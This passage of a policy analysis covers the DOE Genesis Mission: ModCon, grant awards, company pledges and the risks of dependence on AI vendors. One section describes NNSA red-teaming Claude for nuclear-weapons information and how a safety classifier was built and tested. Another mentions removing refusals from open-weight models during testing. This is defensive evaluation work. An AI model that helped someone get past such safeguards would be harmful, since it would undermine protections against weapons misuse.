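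Meta has a stake in this story and gives no accuracy figures. Marking vessels quickly is useful only if the system rarely confuses full ones with empty ones, so the researchers would need to check some of its labels against an expert's. Even so, an expert could spend two days correcting every scan and still be about ten times faster than before.

The project is also a good argument for open weights. Laboratories keep unpublished data on government computers, so the team needed models that it could download and change. But an institution using open weights must still design and enforce its own controls, according to the programme website for Genesis-Science-1, which Argonne National Laboratory hosts.

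### What ModCon adds

The Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). If each project wrote its own software for preparing data and testing models, they would spend much of the money solving the same problems. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, exists to prevent this. Berkeley Lab's *How a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of the mission.

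ModCon has four core teams. Three work on fitting AI into scientific workflows, on data standards, and on agreements with companies and universities. The fourth, led by Stefan Wild of Berkeley, develops shared AI methods, including a test suite called the Genesis Mission Proving Ground. Wild told Berkeley Lab that the Proving Ground will measure robustness and several kinds of scientific validity, and that projects can customise the measures.

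A common test could be ModCon's most valuable product. A team that fine-tunes a model for power grids needs to know whether its model beats the newest general model when both can use the same simulation code. Without an outside test, each team will tend to pick the comparison that makes its work look good. But ModCon is part of the programme it would be judging, and it doesn't appear to have published comparative results yet.

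The Department of Energy's larger awards also favour adaptation and specialised models. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 projects that share $159 million, or about $13 million each. Three of these projects, for example, do not require a new general language model. Berkeley is leading work on a platform that would run particle accelerators at several laboratories. The University of California San Diego is expanding a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train models on it. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a simulation, or "digital twin", that engineers can use to plan the operation of its fusion machine.

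### Why companies need help with nuclear tests

An AI company can't fully judge on its own whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government, so company staff without clearances can't see the correct answers. They may not be able to tell a dangerous answer from a confidently wrong one, and a weapons designer's explanation of the difference could itself be secret. The nuclear weapons laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees them, have people who know the correct answers.

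NNSA began assessing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. That October, President Biden told DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff spent about a year trying to get dangerous information from Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that separate questions about making weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They kept the list's secrecy level low enough that they could share it with the company.

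Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. NNSA couldn't share its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial test questions from NNSA's examples. NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. In preliminary testing on these artificial questions, the classifier found 94.8 percent of the concerning ones and produced no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of the labels were correct, according to Anthropic.

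These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test may have included few harmless questions. The classifier missed 5.2 percent of the concerning questions. If those misses were its only errors and made up 3.8 percent of all the questions, about 73 percent of the questions were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 artificial questions. If the test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms among 80 questions, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent.

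In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose 100 of a million such conversations are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 95 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones. After deploying the classifier, Anthropic found false alarms when events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons. A model that summarises several flagged conversations together then identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running.

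Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that the exercise protects anyone. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she calls the company's promise "security theater" and argues that a model that never saw nuclear secrets in training has none to reveal, so the classifier is moot. This is a good objection to any claim that Claude was about to leak a bomb design. It is a weaker objection to the classifier, which is meant to identify people with a dangerous purpose, because a model might still help them by combining public facts or solving an engineering problem.

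Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have published what the year of testing found, so outsiders can't tell how large the danger was. Such secrecy is hard to avoid with nuclear weapons, but it means the public has to trust two organisations that both benefit from calling the partnership a success.

Anthropic said it would share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Such sharing is an advantage of testing over training. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect dangerous questions, every company can use it, whereas another language model helps only the people who choose it.

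### Testing models on ordinary science

Laboratories can also judge whether a model is good at science. On 28 February 2025, in what OpenAI called the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session, more than 1,000 scientists at nine DOE laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own research. The scientists wrote questions, checked the answers and told the companies where the models had failed.

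Such a trial covers far more specialities than a company could hire experts in, and many of the problems would have been new to the models. But it provided weak evidence, because people chose their own problems and knew which model they were judging, and one day is too short to find out whether a proposed experiment works. The organisers don't appear to have published overall scores. Prospero's blind test, in which every model answered the same questions, was better evidence.

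Los Alamos has also worked with OpenAI on biological risks. In 2024 they announced a study of whether GPT-4o could help people carry out standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells. A written exam can't measure that because much of the difficulty lies in using the equipment. Testing it requires a biology laboratory, which most AI companies don't have.

### Do testers need to know how to train?

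Advocates of a public model sometimes argue that a government can't judge models unless it can build them. The argument has some merit. A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers didn't know how to bring it out. Experienced developers know that a model may do much better with more time to reason, better tools or a little fine-tuning, and that a high score may mean that the test questions were in the training data. For an open-weight model, testers should try to train its refusals away, since anyone who downloads it can do the same.

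But most of this experience comes from post-training. NNSA's staff contributed their knowledge of weapons to the nuclear classifier, and Anthropic did the machine learning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading companies' models without having pretrained a comparable one. A DOE laboratory could learn much of the necessary skill by fine-tuning open-weight models, and the 17-hour job on eight GPUs would be a reasonable start.

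Pretraining experience matters more for questions about how a model acquired an ability. To find out whether certain documents gave a model a dangerous ability, researchers would ideally train it with and without them and compare the results. They can do this with small models, but those may lack the ability. For the largest models, they would need a company to run the experiment or share its records.

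A laboratory that trained a competing model might even find it harder to test companies' models. Companies give testers access to unreleased models and sometimes explain how their safeguards work, and they would be more reluctant to do this for a rival.

Testing depends on that cooperation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Unless Congress makes testing compulsory, a company that dislikes the results can restrict access next time. Politics can also interfere. The government's February order to stop using Anthropic's technology came about six months after NNSA and the company announced the classifier (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether DOE's review of its dealings with Anthropic interrupted the testing.

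### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia would share it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network that year, and by 28 August the machine was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory planned to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

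Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips and roughly a sixth of Frontier's peak speed for AI. That was enough to run an OpenAI model for the three weapons laboratories that was far more capable than any they had trained. Staff could use it on secret problems without sending data to OpenAI.

The arrangement delays the laboratories' access to new models. Seven months passed between the agreement and the announcement, and OpenAI had replaced o3 with GPT-5 on its public service three weeks before the announcement. A classified network has no live connection to the company, so each new model has to go through installation and security checks. The weapons laboratories may therefore always be somewhat behind an ordinary subscriber, but they would be much further behind with a model of their own.

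Los Alamos said that laboratory staff regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications" in science and security. That shows wide adoption but is little evidence of how much the models helped. At a Washington conference in June, Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, had already made the economic case for adapting companies' models. Nextgov reported that he described the companies' huge investments as a platform on which laboratories could build more specialised tools.

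### What the companies have promised

In December 2025, DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including AMD, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Such memorandums usually record intentions without obliging anyone to spend money. All 24 had answered a DOE request for information or already had Genesis projects with the laboratories, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. Meta was not among them, although its models became central to SYNAPS-I. A laboratory can start work with an open-weight model without negotiating a partnership.

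Anthropic offered the laboratories Claude and engineers who would build agents and other tools for them. Google gave scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to its AI co-scientist. NVIDIA offered to help connect the mission's computing platform. It also publishes open scientific models, including some for weather forecasting.

DOE also set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to organise work with outside partners. By July it had 41 companies, nonprofits and foundations as members, along with the laboratories and five NNSA sites. The Department of Energy (2026) said that month that members had committed more than $800 million in computing, model access, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding, but did not say how much was direct funding.

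On 8 October the White House announced $2.4 billion from 11 companies. Edwards (2026), in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*, gives the amounts:

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google | $150 million each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each |

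The two chip makers account for more than 60 percent of the total, and the three developers of leading models account for about a fifth. The October figure probably includes much of what DOE announced in July, because DOE's total in late November was only $2.5 billion.

### Why credits are worth less than cash

The companies' $2.4 billion pledge is nominally twice what DOE asked Congress to provide for Lux, Equinox and Solstice, but it consists of AI tools and computing credits. A laboratory can spend the credits only on the products of the company that gave them. It can't use them to pay a physicist, digitise an old notebook or keep a machine running after the credits expire.

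The companies' pledges also cost them less than face value. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page advertises a 40 percent discount for government buyers from late October. If the company counted its $150 million pledge at list prices, an agency could have bought the same service for $90 million. Providing it probably costs Anthropic even less.

The money is also divided across years, agencies and products. Nvidia's $1 billion covers five years, or $200 million a year, and Anthropic's pledge covers three, or $50 million a year. More than 15 federal agencies share the consortium's resources. A training run needs thousands of identical processors in one place, but the credits come from 11 companies for a variety of products. They could not simply be pooled for training, even though $2.4 billion would rent enough processors for more than 20 frontier-scale runs at the prices behind the $110 million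 estimate for one. Amazon's $50 million of cloud credits would cover less than half the cost of a run even if one project got them all.

For adaptation and everyday use, credits are much more valuable. A project that spends $100,000 a year on a company's model could run for ten years on $1 million in credits. Small grants also rarely cover large computing bills, so free access could let some scientists try methods they would otherwise skip.

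### Was Lockwood right about suppliers?

In 2024 Lockwood warned DOE that AI companies would not behave like its traditional vendors. He argued that Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD exist to help customers do things, while OpenAI and Anthropic want to change the world directly and don't need DOE for that. The AI companies had plenty of money, and their scarce engineers could earn more by improving the next training cluster than by answering a government questionnaire. In his view, DOE would have to offer something better than a low-margin contract and accept being the "helper".

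Later deals suggest that he underestimated the companies' interest. OpenAI announced the Venado agreement within months of his advice, and almost every major American developer has since joined the mission in some form. Axios reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new Trump administration. A company that wants permits for data centres, friendly rules and federal customers has good reason to help a favoured government programme, even if the programme pays little.

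But he was right that DOE would have to offer something besides money. The companies get difficult problems and expert criticism, and they can say that nuclear weapons scientists use their products. They may also get data. Harriet Kung, then acting director of the Office of Science, said at a Washington conference in June 2025 that the laboratories could provide well-curated data to help companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models, according to Nextgov. She also complained that negotiations with companies had been too slow, a problem Lockwood had predicted.

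DOE has since used its grants to bring companies in. It required large teams applying for its $293 million funding round to include a private partner, and encouraged small teams to do the same. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, laboratories or nonprofits. DOE's rules partly explain this participation, so it is weak evidence that companies would have joined unprompted.

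### The risks of dependence

The price of Claude shows how quickly terms can change. In August 2025 Anthropic offered it to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Laboratories were among the users, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. The General Services Administration, which negotiates such deals for the government, ended the agreement after President Trump's order in February 2026. A new agreement, announced in October, takes 40 percent off the normal price. That may still be good value, but a laboratory that had budgeted for $1 would have faced a much higher bill.

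A laboratory can also lose access altogether, as that order showed. Projects can prepare for this by writing software that works with several models and by keeping their prompts, test questions and results in a reusable form. Switching would then take days or weeks, plus the time to check that the new model gives reliable answers. A downloaded open-weight model is safer because it keeps working if a company withdraws access or a payment fails.

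Secret weights are a more lasting problem for research. A scientist who can only send questions to a model can't look inside it to see why it gave an answer, or change it beyond what the company allows. A copy on a government machine doesn't necessarily solve this. Los Alamos has not said whether its staff may examine or fine-tune the OpenAI model on Venado. DOE could make such rights a condition of future agreements, at least for safety research.

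Companies now have several roles at once. Nvidia sells DOE chips, pledged the most to the consortium, and helped run the Prospero study. Anthropic sells Claude to the laboratories, funds Genesis work, and relies on NNSA to test its models. These roles don't prove that anyone has acted badly, and the Prospero team reported that general models beat its own. But a laboratory manager whose projects run on a company's free credits may hesitate to publish a harsh evaluation of that company. The testers should therefore work in a separate group that takes no credits, and keep some of their test questions private so that companies can't train on them.

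Loss of skill would be harder to reverse. If scientists only send questions to company models, the few people at Argonne and Oak Ridge who have kept a training run going on thousands of processors will leave or forget how. DOE would then be worse at buying models as well as building them, because none of its staff could tell whether a company's explanation of a failure made sense. Projects like SYNAPS-I preserve some of this knowledge because their members fine-tune and run models themselves, but pretraining needs separate practice. Repeating AuroraGPT-7B's training run to get that practice would take a negligible share of Aurora's time, so the main cost would be staff salaries.
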